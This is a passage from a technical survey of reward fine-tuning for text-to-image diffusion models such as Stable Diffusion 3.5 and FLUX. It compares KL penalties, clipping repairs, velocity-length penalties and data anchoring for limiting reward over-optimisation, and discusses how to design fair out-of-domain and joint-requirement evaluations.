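KL = (Δt / 2) × (σ_t (1 − t) / (2t) + 1 / σ_t)² × ‖v_tuned − v_base‖²

where Δt is the length of the step and σ_t sets the amount of fresh noise.

Liu and colleagues set σ_t to 0.7 √(t / (1 − t)), which reduces the formula to about 1.6 × Δt × (1 − t)/t × ‖v_tuned − v_base‖². The factor (1 − t)/t is 0.11 at t = 0.9, when the image is mostly noise, and 9 at t = 0.1, when it is nearly finished. If the steps are equally long, the same change in velocity adds 81 times as much to the penalty at t = 0.1 as at t = 0.9. The early steps settle the layout, so the tuned model can add a fourth giraffe fairly freely but has to draw fur much as the base model does.

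### Training with and without the penalty

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards, each with and without the penalty. The second column below gives the score on the training reward, measured on that task's own test prompts. The other scores are held-out metrics measured on DrawBench.

| Training | Training reward | DeQA | Aesthetic Score | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
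|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 | 3.33 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 | 2.94 |
| GenEval, penalty | 0.95 | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 | 3.51 |
| Text, no penalty | 0.93 | 3.66 | 5.13 | 0.58 | 3.15 |
| Text, penalty | 0.92 | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0.95 | 3.42 |
| PickScore, no penalty | 23.41 | 4.16 | 6.15 | 1.24 | 3.57 |
| PickScore, penalty | 23.31 | 4.22 | 5.92 | 1.28 | 3.66 |

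GenEval reached 0.95 with or without the penalty. Without it, DeQA fell from 4.07 to 2.77 and ImageReward halved. With it, DeQA fell only to 4.01 and ImageReward rose to 1.03, although Aesthetic Score still slipped from 5.39 to 5.25.

PickScore training did no such damage, even without the penalty. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because PickScore overlaps with the scores used for testing. But without the penalty, the pictures converged on a single style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical results. Every score in the table is computed on one image at a time, so none of them can measure this loss of diversity. The reward includes nothing for variety either, so if one style scores even slightly higher than the rest, the reward is highest when every picture has that style.

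*PRDP* (2024) reports tests with an aesthetic reward that ignores the prompt. DDPO, trained without a KL penalty on the names of 45 animals, ended up making similar images for all of them. *PRDP*'s own method, which includes the penalty, still produced the animal named in the prompt.

A developer could also limit the damage by stopping an unpenalised run early. Liu and colleagues say that this is not equivalent to using the penalty, because a run stopped early keeps its image quality but misses part of the reward, whereas a penalised run eventually reaches the full reward with its quality mostly intact. The final scores don't prove this, since the unpenalised run may have passed 0.95 long before it ended, so the argument rests on the training curves of the two runs.

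The penalty makes training take longer, and Liu and colleagues say that some prompts still show occasional reward hacking. A study by He and colleagues measured the slowdown on counting, training for 2,000 steps on prompts with one to nine objects. Accuracy rose from 0.28 to 0.77 without a penalty, but only to 0.56 with β at 0.01 and to 0.41 with β at 0.04. On prompts for ten objects, accuracy rose from 0.01 in the base model to 0.28 without the penalty, 0.27 with the weaker one and 0.09 with the stronger one. The weaker penalty therefore reduced the gain on the counts used in training but made almost no difference on the unfamiliar one.

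*iADD* (2026) compares methods at a fixed level of diversity or a fixed level of reward, which is fairer than comparing final checkpoints. In its experiments, a KL penalty made training more resistant to reward hacking, but the paper's own method, which has no penalty, did better.

Some models seem not to need a KL penalty. In *dFlowGRPO*, Wan, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tuned FUDOKI, which builds images from discrete tokens, without one. GenEval rose from 61% to 93% in one run and PickScore from 20.87 to 23.00 in another, and they found no evident reward hacking in their other metrics.

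### Repairing the clipping

The KL penalty charges for every change, useful or harmful. *GRPO-Guard* drops it and relies on clipping instead, after repairing the bias that keeps clipping from restraining moves that led to good scores. The logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability is

log ratio = −‖Δμ‖² / (2σ_t²Δt) − Δμ·ε / (σ_t√Δt)

where Δμ is the shift between the old and new centres of the bell curve and ε is the random noise in that move. The second term averages zero. The first is the source of the bias, and it has the same form as the KL formula, with the model that made the images in place of the base model. Wang and colleagues found that plain *Flow-GRPO* never clipped a move at the upper limit.

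Their repair cancels the first term and multiplies the rest by σ_t√Δt. This leaves −Δμ·ε, which averages to zero at every step, so both limits work. Under *Flow-GRPO*, the largest updates were also about 20 times the size of the smallest, and a further correction reduces that ratio to 2.5.

Wang and colleagues test the result with a "gold score". They divide each of the HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward scores by the base model's value and average the three, so the base model scores 1. The name overstates the score's reliability, since all three components are themselves model-based. The FLUX runs use DanceGRPO, which is closely related to *Flow-GRPO*.

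| Model and training reward | Reward, plain | Reward, repaired | Gold score, plain | Gold score, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GenEval | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, text | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX.1-dev, text | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

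The repair helped in all five cases, but the GenEval run on Stable Diffusion still ended 11% below the base model. ImageReward fell from 1.06 to 0.87 in that run, whereas it rose from 0.87 to 1.03 in *Flow-GRPO*'s penalised run at the same GenEval score. The two tests use different prompts, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the KL penalty probably protects better here. It is also slower, since *Flow-GRPO* needed more than 5,000 steps and the repaired run took 1,860.

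People compared 100 pairs of images for each of the GenEval and text tasks and clearly preferred the repaired version's image quality to that of unpenalised runs, but those runs are a weak baseline. Wang and colleagues also say that the repair can't remove reward hacking caused by flaws in the reward itself.

### Limiting the length of the velocity

In *NORMGUARD*, Pan, Pang and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of the drift that causes the visible damage. They tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore with three methods: *DiffusionNFT*, AWM (which weights the ordinary denoising loss by the advantage) and DPO (which learns from pairs of better and worse images). All three made the velocities 5% to 15% longer than the base model's.

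Longer velocities overshoot. If every velocity grows by a fraction δ, the total squared size of the values in the compressed image grows by about 2δ, so 10% longer velocities add roughly 20%. This causes harsh contrast, over-sharpened edges and odd white balance in the finished picture. A high guidance scale also lengthens the velocity, but the sampler can correct that by shrinking it back. When Pan and colleagues shrank the velocities of the tuned models, the reward barely changed and the images still had over-sharpened edges and unnatural lighting. They concluded that the network had adapted to the longer velocities during training.

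Their remedy is to add a penalty during training:

λ × max(0, (‖v_tuned‖² − ‖v_base‖²) / ‖v_base‖²)

Suppose the base velocity is (3, 4), which has length 5. If λ is 1, the length penalty is 0.21 for stretching it to (3.3, 4.4) and zero for turning it to (4, 3). The squared difference in the KL penalty is 0.25 for the stretch and 2 for the turn, so the KL penalty mostly discourages changes of direction, which may be the useful changes.

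The penalty left the reward almost unchanged. Two vision-language models, Qwen3.5 and GPT-4.1, compared images from the same training with and without the penalty. Both chose the penalised version more often in all seven set-ups, which covered two base models and two rewards. With *DiffusionNFT* and PickScore on Stable Diffusion, GPT-4.1 chose the penalised version in 67% of comparisons and the unpenalised version in 30%. A detector of AI-generated images also rated the penalised images more realistic in six of the seven set-ups. The main comparison had no human judges and did not include the untuned model, so the penalised images may still look less natural than the base model's.

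Pan and colleagues also tested early stopping directly, on a version of FLUX.2. After 200 iterations, the penalised model beat the unpenalised model's checkpoints from iterations 160, 180 and 200 on reward, realism and the judge's quality rating. The unpenalised model's realism was falling, so a much earlier checkpoint might have done better on that measure. In another test on the same model, adding the length penalty to a KL penalty raised the realism score from 0.256 to 0.329, so the two penalties evidently restrain different things.

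### Anchoring to images instead of the base model

The KL penalty does little to prevent a loss of variety, because it averages over the tuned model's own images. Suppose half of the base model's images for a prompt are photographs and half are paintings, and tuning removes the paintings. The divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69, even when no paintings are left. The forward KL divergence averages over the base model's images instead. It is 1.6 when 1% of the tuned model's images are paintings, 3.9 when 0.01% are, and infinite when none are.

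Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, use the forward version with a fixed collection of images as the anchor. Their method, DDRL, maximises the reward while continuing ordinary denoising training on that collection. A model that forgot how to make paintings would do badly at denoising the collection's paintings. They argue that existing limits fail because the penalties are "unreliable". A likely reason is that the usual penalty relies on the base model's velocity predictions for the tuned model's noisy images, which may be unlike anything the base model was trained on.

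The main test of DDRL is human judgement, which is better evidence than another automatic score. According to NVIDIA, where part of the team works, people preferred DDRL most in double-blind votes, and it reduced the reward hacking seen in other methods. NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict2.5 model uses DDRL.

### Penalising only the suspicious images

He et al. keep the KL penalty but apply it only to the roughly 10% of images with the highest suspicion scores. An image's suspicion score is its rank on the training reward minus its average rank on two other scores, Aesthetic Score and ImageReward. For example, an image that beats 95% of the batch on the training reward, but only 20% on Aesthetic Score and 10% on ImageReward, has a suspicion score of 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80.

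The method, GARDO, makes two more changes. It replaces the base model with the current model as the anchor when the model has drifted past a threshold or after a set number of steps. It also multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, as measured by an image-recognition network, which gives near-duplicates smaller advantages. It leaves negative advantages unchanged so that a bad image doesn't benefit from being unusual.

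These results come from 2,000 steps of GenEval training on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Diversity is the average distance between images for the same prompt.

| Training | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| Fixed penalty, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the diversity change | 0.95 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
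| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO learned as fast as the unpenalised run and avoided most of the damage. Its HPSv3 score still ended below the base model's, and further below that of the fixed-penalty run, which had reached only 0.81 on GenEval. *Flow-GRPO* reached 0.95 with a fixed penalty in a longer run, so GARDO's main advantage here may be speed. Part of the gain in diversity is to be expected, because training rewards distances computed with the same kind of network used to measure diversity. On the counting task, though, GARDO matched the unpenalised run's 0.77 for one to nine objects and scored 0.38 against its 0.28 for ten.

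A moving anchor limits how fast the model drifts but no longer ties it to the original base model. When He and colleagues extended a text run from 600 to 1,400 steps, text accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.96, but HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51 and GenEval fell from 0.65 to 0.60.

He and colleagues also tested whether dividing by the group's standard deviation causes reward hacking, which *Pref-GRPO* calls an illusory advantage. Leaving out the division in an unpenalised GenEval run raised HPSv3 only from 6.73 to 6.91, so the division explains little of the damage in this case.

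### Similar spelling, very different pictures

Bergmeister, Jegelka and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforce Adjoint Matching*, build the anchor into what the network learns to output. Their method, RAM, makes an image, scores it and blends it with fresh noise. The network then learns to output

v_base + r × (v − v_tuned)

where v is the velocity that leads back to this image and r is the normalised reward multiplied by a chosen coefficient. If v_base and v_tuned are both 0.8, v is 1.0 and r is 0.5, the target is 0.9. If r is zero, the target is the base model's own answer. A smaller coefficient therefore keeps the model closer to the base model, as a larger β does in the KL penalty.

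They compared four methods on text rendering, again with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium:

| Method | OCR accuracy | DeQA | Aesthetic Score | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.56 | 4.08 | 5.41 | 0.82 | 22.40 |
| *Flow-GRPO* | 0.92 | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0.95 | 22.44 |
| *DiffusionNFT* | 0.96 | 3.01 | 4.87 | −0.97 | 20.26 |
| AWM | 0.97 | 2.83 | 5.01 | −0.85 | 20.56 |
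| RAM | 0.97 | 3.90 | 5.23 | 0.44 | 21.83 |

The last three spell almost equally well, but their ImageReward scores range from −0.97 to 0.44, so high spelling accuracy didn't require pictures as poor as those from *DiffusionNFT* and AWM. Some of the gap may come from the test conditions. Bergmeister and colleagues retrained *DiffusionNFT* and AWM and scored them without classifier-free guidance, because guidance lowered their text accuracy, but scored RAM with it. They also trained every model until its reward levelled off or began to fall, which left plenty of time for over-optimisation.

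The comparison between RAM and *Flow-GRPO* looks more like a real trade-off, since RAM renders text more accurately and *Flow-GRPO* scores better on everything else. Bergmeister and colleagues report that using a smaller reward coefficient or stopping RAM earlier improves the pictures but makes the text less accurate. But on GenEval, RAM reached 0.97 and also raised ImageReward from 0.82 to 1.19, so the trade-off depends on the reward.

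### Whether a limit on drift can replace several rewards

Developers wouldn't need to balance several rewards if a limit protected everything that a single reward misses. The KL penalty came close in the GenEval and text runs above, where it kept the general scores near or above the base model's. A limit can also protect abilities that other rewards measure. After 600 steps of text training, He and colleagues measured a GenEval score of 0.52 without a penalty and 0.65 with GARDO, compared with 0.63 for the base model.

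They also compared GARDO with an unpenalised weighted sum of text (0.8), Aesthetic Score (0.1) and ImageReward (0.1). The sum improved text accuracy much more slowly than GARDO did. But the comparison covers only the text reward during training, so it doesn't show which method made better pictures. GARDO also uses the two extra scores, to decide which images to penalise.

The penalty can also fail to prevent losses. The PickScore specialist that Zheng and colleagues tested had lost some of its ability to follow instructions, with its GenEval score falling from 0.63 to 0.54. It was probably trained with the penalty, since its other scores nearly match those of *Flow-GRPO*'s penalised run. Wang and colleagues found no such loss in a PickScore run of 1,020 steps without a penalty, where GenEval rose to 0.67. The length of training may explain the difference, since the *Flow-GRPO* run took more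 than 3,000 steps.

The larger problem is that a limit on drift can only preserve what the base model already does well. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium starts with an OCR accuracy of about 0.59, so staying close to it doesn't help someone who needs legible signs. GARDO's GenEval run raised OCR accuracy only to 0.68, while the five-reward model from Zheng and colleagues reached 0.91, along with 0.94 on GenEval.

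Limiting how far the model moves also requires choosing how to balance that limit against the rewards. Under the KL penalty, the base model's log-probability for an image acts as one more reward, weighted by β. Liu and colleagues needed a different β for PickScore than for their other two rewards. Even methods that balance several rewards, such as *MARBLE*, keep a KL penalty.

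## What a test on unfamiliar prompts has to separate

Many researchers who tune image generators also run a test they call "out-of-domain" to find out whether the gains carry over to unfamiliar cases. Some of these tests change the prompts, some change the score, and some change both, which makes it hard to tell which change caused a drop.

### Four meanings of "out-of-domain"

Take a model that learned to count from prompts like "a photo of three giraffes", none of which asked for more than four objects. Researchers could test it on any of these:

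- A new prompt from the same template, such as "a photo of four giraffes". The model has practised on three giraffes and on four zebras, but not on this combination.
- The same template with an unseen object or a larger count, such as "a photo of six giraffes".
- A prompt of another kind. It may be long, or a list of styles, like "fantasy, pastel, absurdist, photo, tiny teapot house matchbox", which Liu and colleagues used. It may also require knowledge. One DrawBench prompt describes "a large keyboard musical instrument with a wooden case" without ever using the word piano.
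- A familiar prompt with a held-out metric. The prompt might again ask for giraffes, but ImageReward scores the picture, although training used only the counting reward.

A new prompt from the same template as the training prompts is a weaker test than it sounds. Liu and colleagues remove every test prompt from the training set, including versions that name the two objects in the opposite order. But with 80 kinds of object and counts from two to four, only 240 counting prompts are possible, so the training set will usually contain prompts similar to a given test prompt.

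In *DiffusionNFT*, Zheng and colleagues use "out-of-domain" to describe metrics they did not train on, namely Aesthetic Score, ImageReward and UnifiedReward. The prompts also differ, since these scores come from DrawBench and the general training prompts came from Pick-a-Pic. PickScore was measured on the same DrawBench prompts but counts as in-domain because it was a training reward.

Ping, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-DPPO*, apply "out-of-domain" to the prompts instead. Their method is a variant of *Flow-GRPO* that limits each update by the exact KL divergence between the old and new model instead of clipping a probability ratio. They train on template prompts from GenEval2, a harder successor to GenEval, and count any score on the free-form prompts kept for testing as out-of-domain, even if that score was a training reward. If a model is trained on PickScore and tested with PickScore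 on new free-form prompts, the result is therefore out-of-domain in *Flow-DPPO* but in-domain in the other paper.

### What the published tests cover

The table below sorts the tests of four methods by prompt and by metric. Requirement checks are scores, such as GenEval and OCR accuracy, that measure whether an image matches what the prompt explicitly asks for. The other two columns contain model-based scores.

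| Test prompts | Requirement check | Score used in training | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompts from the training template or collection | *Flow-GRPO*, *DiffusionNFT*, *MARBLE*, *Flow-DPPO* | *Flow-GRPO* (PickScore run), *Flow-DPPO* (several rewards) | *Flow-DPPO* (one reward) |
| Same template, unseen objects or larger counts | *Flow-GRPO* | – | – |
| Short prompts from another template or benchmark | *Flow-GRPO*, *DiffusionNFT* (single-reward models) | – | – |
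| Free-form prompts | – | all four | all four |

Comparing results within a column shows the effect of the prompts, and comparing within a row shows the effect of the metric. Ping and colleagues come closest to allowing both comparisons, because they compute CLIP, PickScore and HPSv2 on both template and free-form prompts. In one of their runs, tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with plain *Flow-GRPO* on GenEval2 alone raised PickScore from 21.00 to 21.21 on template prompts but lowered it from 19.99 to 19.33 on free-form ones. The model and the metric are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the prompts.

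How unfamiliar a free-form prompt is depends on what the model was trained on. For a model tuned only on GenEval prompts, DrawBench prompts are a different kind. The five-reward model from Zheng and colleagues was trained on free-form prompts from Pick-a-Pic, so DrawBench tests it only on a new collection of the same kind.

The most important gap is at the bottom left. None of the four papers tests whether a model that has learned to draw four giraffes for the prompt "a photo of four giraffes" still does so when the giraffes appear halfway through a long description of a savannah at dusk. Template prompts are easier to test because the template supplies the correct answer automatically and GenEval's detector only has to recognise 80 kinds of object. With free-form prompts, somebody has to write out the requirements and find a way to check each one.

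The text-rendering prompts are a partial test. One of them describes a close-up of a medicine bottle with a label that reads "Consult Doctor", against a neutral background. However, OCR accuracy measures only the lettering, and the training prompts were of the same kind. The WISE benchmark, which Hong and colleagues used, is closer to a full test, but its overall rating for consistency with the prompt doesn't show which requirement failed.

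The second row also has a gap. Liu and colleagues tested whether the model draws the right number of objects when the count is larger than any in training, but they did not test how good those pictures look.

### Why held-out metrics may not be independent

Many held-out metrics probably share some of the training reward's flaws. PickScore, HPSv2.1, CLIPScore and Aesthetic Score are all built on CLIP, so if CLIP's features barely capture a bent tennis racket, all four scores will probably miss it. Training on three of these scores and holding out Aesthetic Score is therefore a weaker check than it would be if the four were independent.

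The training data can have similar biases. The first version of HPS, described in *Human Preference Score* (2023), was trained on choices made by people in a Discord channel for Stable Diffusion users. The paper warns that these people represent only a small part of the world's taste, and that many of the prompts come from experienced users and don't resemble normal language. Wu and colleagues designed a less biased way to collect data for version 2. PickScore and ImageReward were also trained on prompts written by users of image generators.

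Metrics built on different networks can still share a bias. ImageReward is built on BLIP and HPSv2 on CLIP, yet *Guidance Matters* (2026) reports that both strongly favour images made with a large guidance scale. Pan and colleagues found that reward-tuning increases the magnitude of a model's velocities, much as high guidance does. A tuned model could therefore raise both scores by making images that look like high-guidance ones, whether or not people prefer them.

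This seems to have happened in the *Pref-GRPO* experiment with HPSv2, where the held-out preference and aesthetic scores rose even as the images became oversaturated. The only score that fell was GenEval, which doesn't depend on a model of taste.

A simple formula shows how much agreement between related metrics is worth. If k equally noisy metrics have errors with a correlation of c, their average is as precise as the average of

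k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

independent metrics. With three metrics and a correlation of 0.7, that is 3 / 2.4 = 1.25. The 0.7 is invented, since none of the four papers reports how the errors of its metrics correlate. The formula is also optimistic here, because it treats the errors as random, and training actively looks for images that the reward overrates. If the held-out metrics overrate the same images, training will raise all of them together.

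### Meeting every requirement in the same picture

Separate scores also leave open how often a single image gets everything right. Suppose a model meets each of five criteria 90% of the time. Out of 100 images, ten fail on each criterion. If no image fails on more than one, 50 images have a fault and only 50 meet all five. If the same ten images fail on everything, 90 meet all five. If the failures are independent, the share is 0.9⁵, or 59%. In general, with pass rates p_k,

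1 − Σ(1 − p_k) ≤ joint pass rate ≤ the smallest p_k

and the joint rate can't be below zero.

*Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (2025) measures the dependence between failures by dividing the joint pass rate by the product of each criterion's pass rate. The ratio is 1 if failures are independent, below 1 if they are spread over more images than expected by chance, and above 1 if they cluster in the same images. In the example with five criteria, the ratio can range from 0.85 to 1.52.

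Neither *DiffusionNFT* nor *MARBLE* reports the figures this calculation needs. Both compute GenEval on template prompts, OCR accuracy on text prompts and the remaining scores on DrawBench, so neither scores any image on both its objects and its lettering. Even the lower limit of 50% doesn't apply, because it assumes that all the rates come from the same images. A prompt for four giraffes beside a sign reading COFFEE is harder than a prompt for either alone, so both pass rates could fall below 90% and the joint rate below 50%.

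Zhao and colleagues show all five advantages for individual training images, and few images have positive advantages on all five rewards. But an advantage measures how an image scores relative to the average, not whether the image is acceptable. If the five rewards were unrelated, only about one image in 32 would be above average on all of them, however good the model was.

A few studies do report joint results. Abraham, Alirezaie and Rahnama (2026), in *LogicVal*, asked image generators for simple scenes of coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders that had to satisfy one, three or six logical constraints, such as "Every cube object has a sphere object behind it." Human annotators recorded the objects in every image, and a logic program compared the record with the constraints. These are the results for Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image:

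| Constraints in the prompt | Images that satisfy all of them | Expected if failures were independent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | – | – |
| 3 | 48% | 59% | 0.81 |
| 6 | 20% | 35% | 0.57 |

The model did worse than independence predicts. Each constraint may have become harder to satisfy in a crowded prompt, or the failures may have been spread over more images. The pass rate of each constraint within the combined prompts would help distinguish these explanations. The evidence is also limited, since the 20% comes from at most 50 images (25 sets of six constraints, each worded in two ways).

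*EPIC* (2026) reports that FLUX.2-Klein-9B met 79% of the individual requirements in GenEval2 but only 34% of the prompts in full. *EPIC*'s method, which checks each requirement during generation and tries variations of the prompt, raised the first figure by 11 points to 90% and the second by 37 points to 71%. If a prompt had four or five requirements and the model met each one independently 79% of the time, it would meet all of them 31% to 39% of the time, close to the 34% observed. But GenEval2's prompts vary in length, so the averages alone don't show whether the failures were independent.

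Neither study tests the effect of reward-tuning, but Ping and colleagues report a joint score for tuned models, the GenEval2 version of a measure called Soft-TIFA. It splits a prompt into questions with known answers, and a vision-language model gives each correct answer a probability. The score is the geometric mean of these probabilities, which drops sharply if one is low. If four answers have a probability of 0.99 and the fifth has 0.10, the ordinary average is 0.81 and the geometric mean is 0.63. The score is not a pass rate, because this image clearly fails one requirement and still gets 0.63. It also does not measure the picture's overall appeal.

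To include appeal in a joint pass rate, researchers would need to define what counts as a pass on appeal. For example, a tuned model's image could pass if people think it looks at least as good as the base model's image for the same prompt. Researchers would then mark every image on every criterion and report the separate pass rates alongside the joint one.

### What a fair comparison holds constant

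The sampler and number of steps used to generate test images can change the scores as much as tuning does, so they should be the same for the original and tuned models. Scores logged during *Flow-GRPO* training aren't comparable with test scores, because training samples images in fewer steps and with more noise.

Guidance needs the most care because scores reported together may come from different guidance settings. In one comparison, Zheng and colleagues measured the OCR accuracy of their text-tuned models without guidance but used guidance for all the other scores, which they say compensates for damage done by training on text alone. A user therefore can't assume that one setting gives both the reported OCR accuracy of 0.97 and the GenEval score of 0.54. *Guidance Matters* suggests a stricter test for new guidance methods, which is to estimate the ordinary guidance scale that would have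 a similar effect and compare the method with that scale instead of the default. Researchers could test reward-tuned models in the same way by comparing them with the base model at several guidance scales.

The models being compared should also be tested at the same resolution. Zheng and colleagues tested their tuned model at 512 × 512 pixels, but they tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a larger model that it outperformed, at 1,024 × 1,024.

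Rival methods also need comparable training. The official text-tuned *Flow-GRPO* model scores 0.95 on ImageReward. When Zheng and colleagues ran *Flow-GRPO* themselves, starting from the base model without guidance, the text-tuned model scored 0.31. A new method could look much better than *Flow-GRPO* or only slightly better, depending on which version is the baseline.

Both models should also make the same number of images from the same starting noise. With one image for each of DrawBench's 200 prompts, a model with a true pass rate of 90% will usually score between 86% and 94%. Making more images per prompt narrows that range, but only repeated training runs can show how much of a result is due to luck in training.

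Near-duplicates between training and test prompts should be removed, including prompts that differ only in word order. Liu and colleagues describe this step for GenEval but not for the text-rendering prompts, all of which GPT-4o wrote. Ping and colleagues generated 20,000 training prompts from the official GenEval2 template and tested on the benchmark's 800 official prompts, but don't mention removing overlaps.

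Researchers should disclose any prompt rewriting and apply it to every model. Some systems have a language model expand or clarify the user's prompt before the image generator receives it. If researchers rewrite prompts only for the tuned model, part of its gain comes from the rewriting. Rewriting can also make an unfamiliar prompt familiar. Once a language model has turned a description of a keyboard instrument into "a photo of a piano", the test no longer shows whether the image generator could have understood the original.

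## Whether the gains hold on unfamiliar prompts

Early tests of transfer were simple. AlignProp (2023) and TDPO (2024), which both tune Stable Diffusion, trained on prompts naming common animals and tested on animals left out of training. The Pinterest team's 2024 study trained on more than a million prompts and tested on PartiPrompts, a varied public set. The animal tests used learned scores for beauty or preference, so they could show that a new look carried over to new subjects, but not that the model followed new instructions. Newer tests leave chosen objects or counts out of training, or use a harder benchmark, and check what is in the picture.

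### New objects and larger counts

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on prompts that used 60 of GenEval's 80 object classes and tested it on prompts built from the other 20. Wan and colleagues did the same with FUDOKI, the token-based model.

| Skill, on the 20 unseen classes | Stable Diffusion, before | After | FUDOKI, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
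| Two objects | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Counting | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Colour | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Position | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Two objects in different colours | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Overall | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.77 |

Every skill improved in both models, but the "unseen" objects were absent only from reward-tuning. These everyday objects all appeared in the base model's original training, so the test is whether the model can count and place things it could already draw. Some of the gain did not carry over. The Stable Diffusion model tuned on all 80 classes scores 0.99 on position in the standard test, compared with 0.84 here.

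The FUDOKI result is less certain because Wan and colleagues ran both the tuned and untuned versions without classifier-free guidance. On the standard GenEval test, guidance alone raises the untuned FUDOKI's score from 0.61 to 0.77, so guidance might provide some of the improvement on unseen objects without tuning.

Gains in counting shrink when prompts ask for more objects than the training prompts did. Liu and colleagues trained a model on prompts for two, three or four objects. Its accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.95 on those counts and from 0.13 to 0.48 on prompts for five or six objects. Tuning therefore removed 90% of the errors within the training range and 40% just outside it. In He and colleagues' counting runs, described earlier, accuracy dropped similarly at ten objects after training on one to nine.

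### Better odds or new abilities

A tuned model may score higher on an unseen prompt because it learned something new, or because it now reliably makes a picture that the base model made only occasionally. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, separated the two by giving the base model more attempts. They generated 32 images for each of GenEval's 553 prompts, none of which the tuned model had trained on, and computed pass@k, the chance that at least one of k images is correct. With n images, of which m are correct, the estimate is

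pass@k = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 4 of the 32 images are correct, pass@8 is 0.70. Zhang and Liu required the exact number of objects, which is stricter than GenEval's own rule and lowers all the scores. The tuned model is the public *Flow-GRPO* version trained on GenEval.

| Skill | Base, 1 image | Base, 32 images | Tuned, 1 image | Tuned, 32 images | Base images needed to match one tuned image |
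|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 4 |
| Two objects | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 10 |
| Counting | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 8 |
| Colour | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 5 |
| Two objects in different colours | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 8 |
| Position | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 1.00 | more than 128 |

For the first four skills, the base model could already solve nearly every prompt within 32 tries. Tuning made it succeed more often, which Zhang and Liu call sharpening. A developer could get most of that benefit by generating eight images and using the detector to pick one, though this takes eight times as much compute.

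The results are different for position prompts. The base model never solved 31 of the 100 prompts in 32 tries, but the tuned model solves those 93% of the time. The base model could draw the objects but rarely arranged them correctly. When Zhang and Liu looked only at images where both objects were present, the base model had arranged them as requested in 5% of cases and the tuned model in 98%, a change they call "unlocking".

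They then trained their own model only on position prompts and held back 20 object classes, to see when each kind of gain appears. The last two columns cover prompts that the base model never solved in 32 tries.

| Training images generated | Accuracy, both objects practised | Accuracy, both objects held back | Unsolved prompts, objects practised | Unsolved prompts, objects held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
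| 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| 26,000 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 44,000 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 64,000 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| 78,000 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| 95,000 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.13 |

The early gain was the same for practised and unpractised objects. The new ability came later, mostly with objects the model had practised placing. Among test prompts with practised objects, accuracy was 0.53 both on the fifty that occurred in training and on the nine that did not, so the ability did not depend on having seen the exact prompt.

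This was a single run on one graphics processor, and progress stalled between 78,000 and 95,000 images for reasons Zhang and Liu don't know. With more training, scores on unpractised objects probably largely catch up, since Liu and colleagues reached 0.84 on position with their own unpractised objects.

### Other benchmarks of short prompts

Liu et al. and Wan et al. both tested their GenEval-tuned models on T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark that uses different objects from GenEval and covers a wider range of relations.

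| Skill | Stable Diffusion, before | After | FUDOKI, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the picture (2D) | 0.285 | 0.545 | 0.103 | 0.279 |
| Position in depth (3D) | 0.374 | 0.447 | 0.216 | 0.307 |
| Number | 0.593 | 0.675 | 0.378 | 0.437 |
| Colour | 0.799 | 0.838 | 0.464 | 0.553 |
| Shape | 0.567 | 0.613 | 0.349 | 0.394 |
| Texture | 0.734 | 0.724 | 0.430 | 0.507 |
| Non-spatial relations | 0.315 | 0.320 | 0.285 | 0.292 |

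The largest gain by far is in 2D position, where the base models were weakest and where *Flow-GRPO* concentrated its training prompts. Number and colour also improved. Wan and colleagues attribute the gains to these categories' resemblance to the GenEval prompts. That can't be the whole explanation, because depth and shape improved too, and GenEval has no prompts for either.

The texture score fell slightly in one model and rose clearly in the other, so there is no sign that tuning generally makes texture worse. The score for non-spatial relations, such as one person holding something, hardly changed, but it barely differs between models anyway. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, three quite different untuned models scored within 0.002 of each other.

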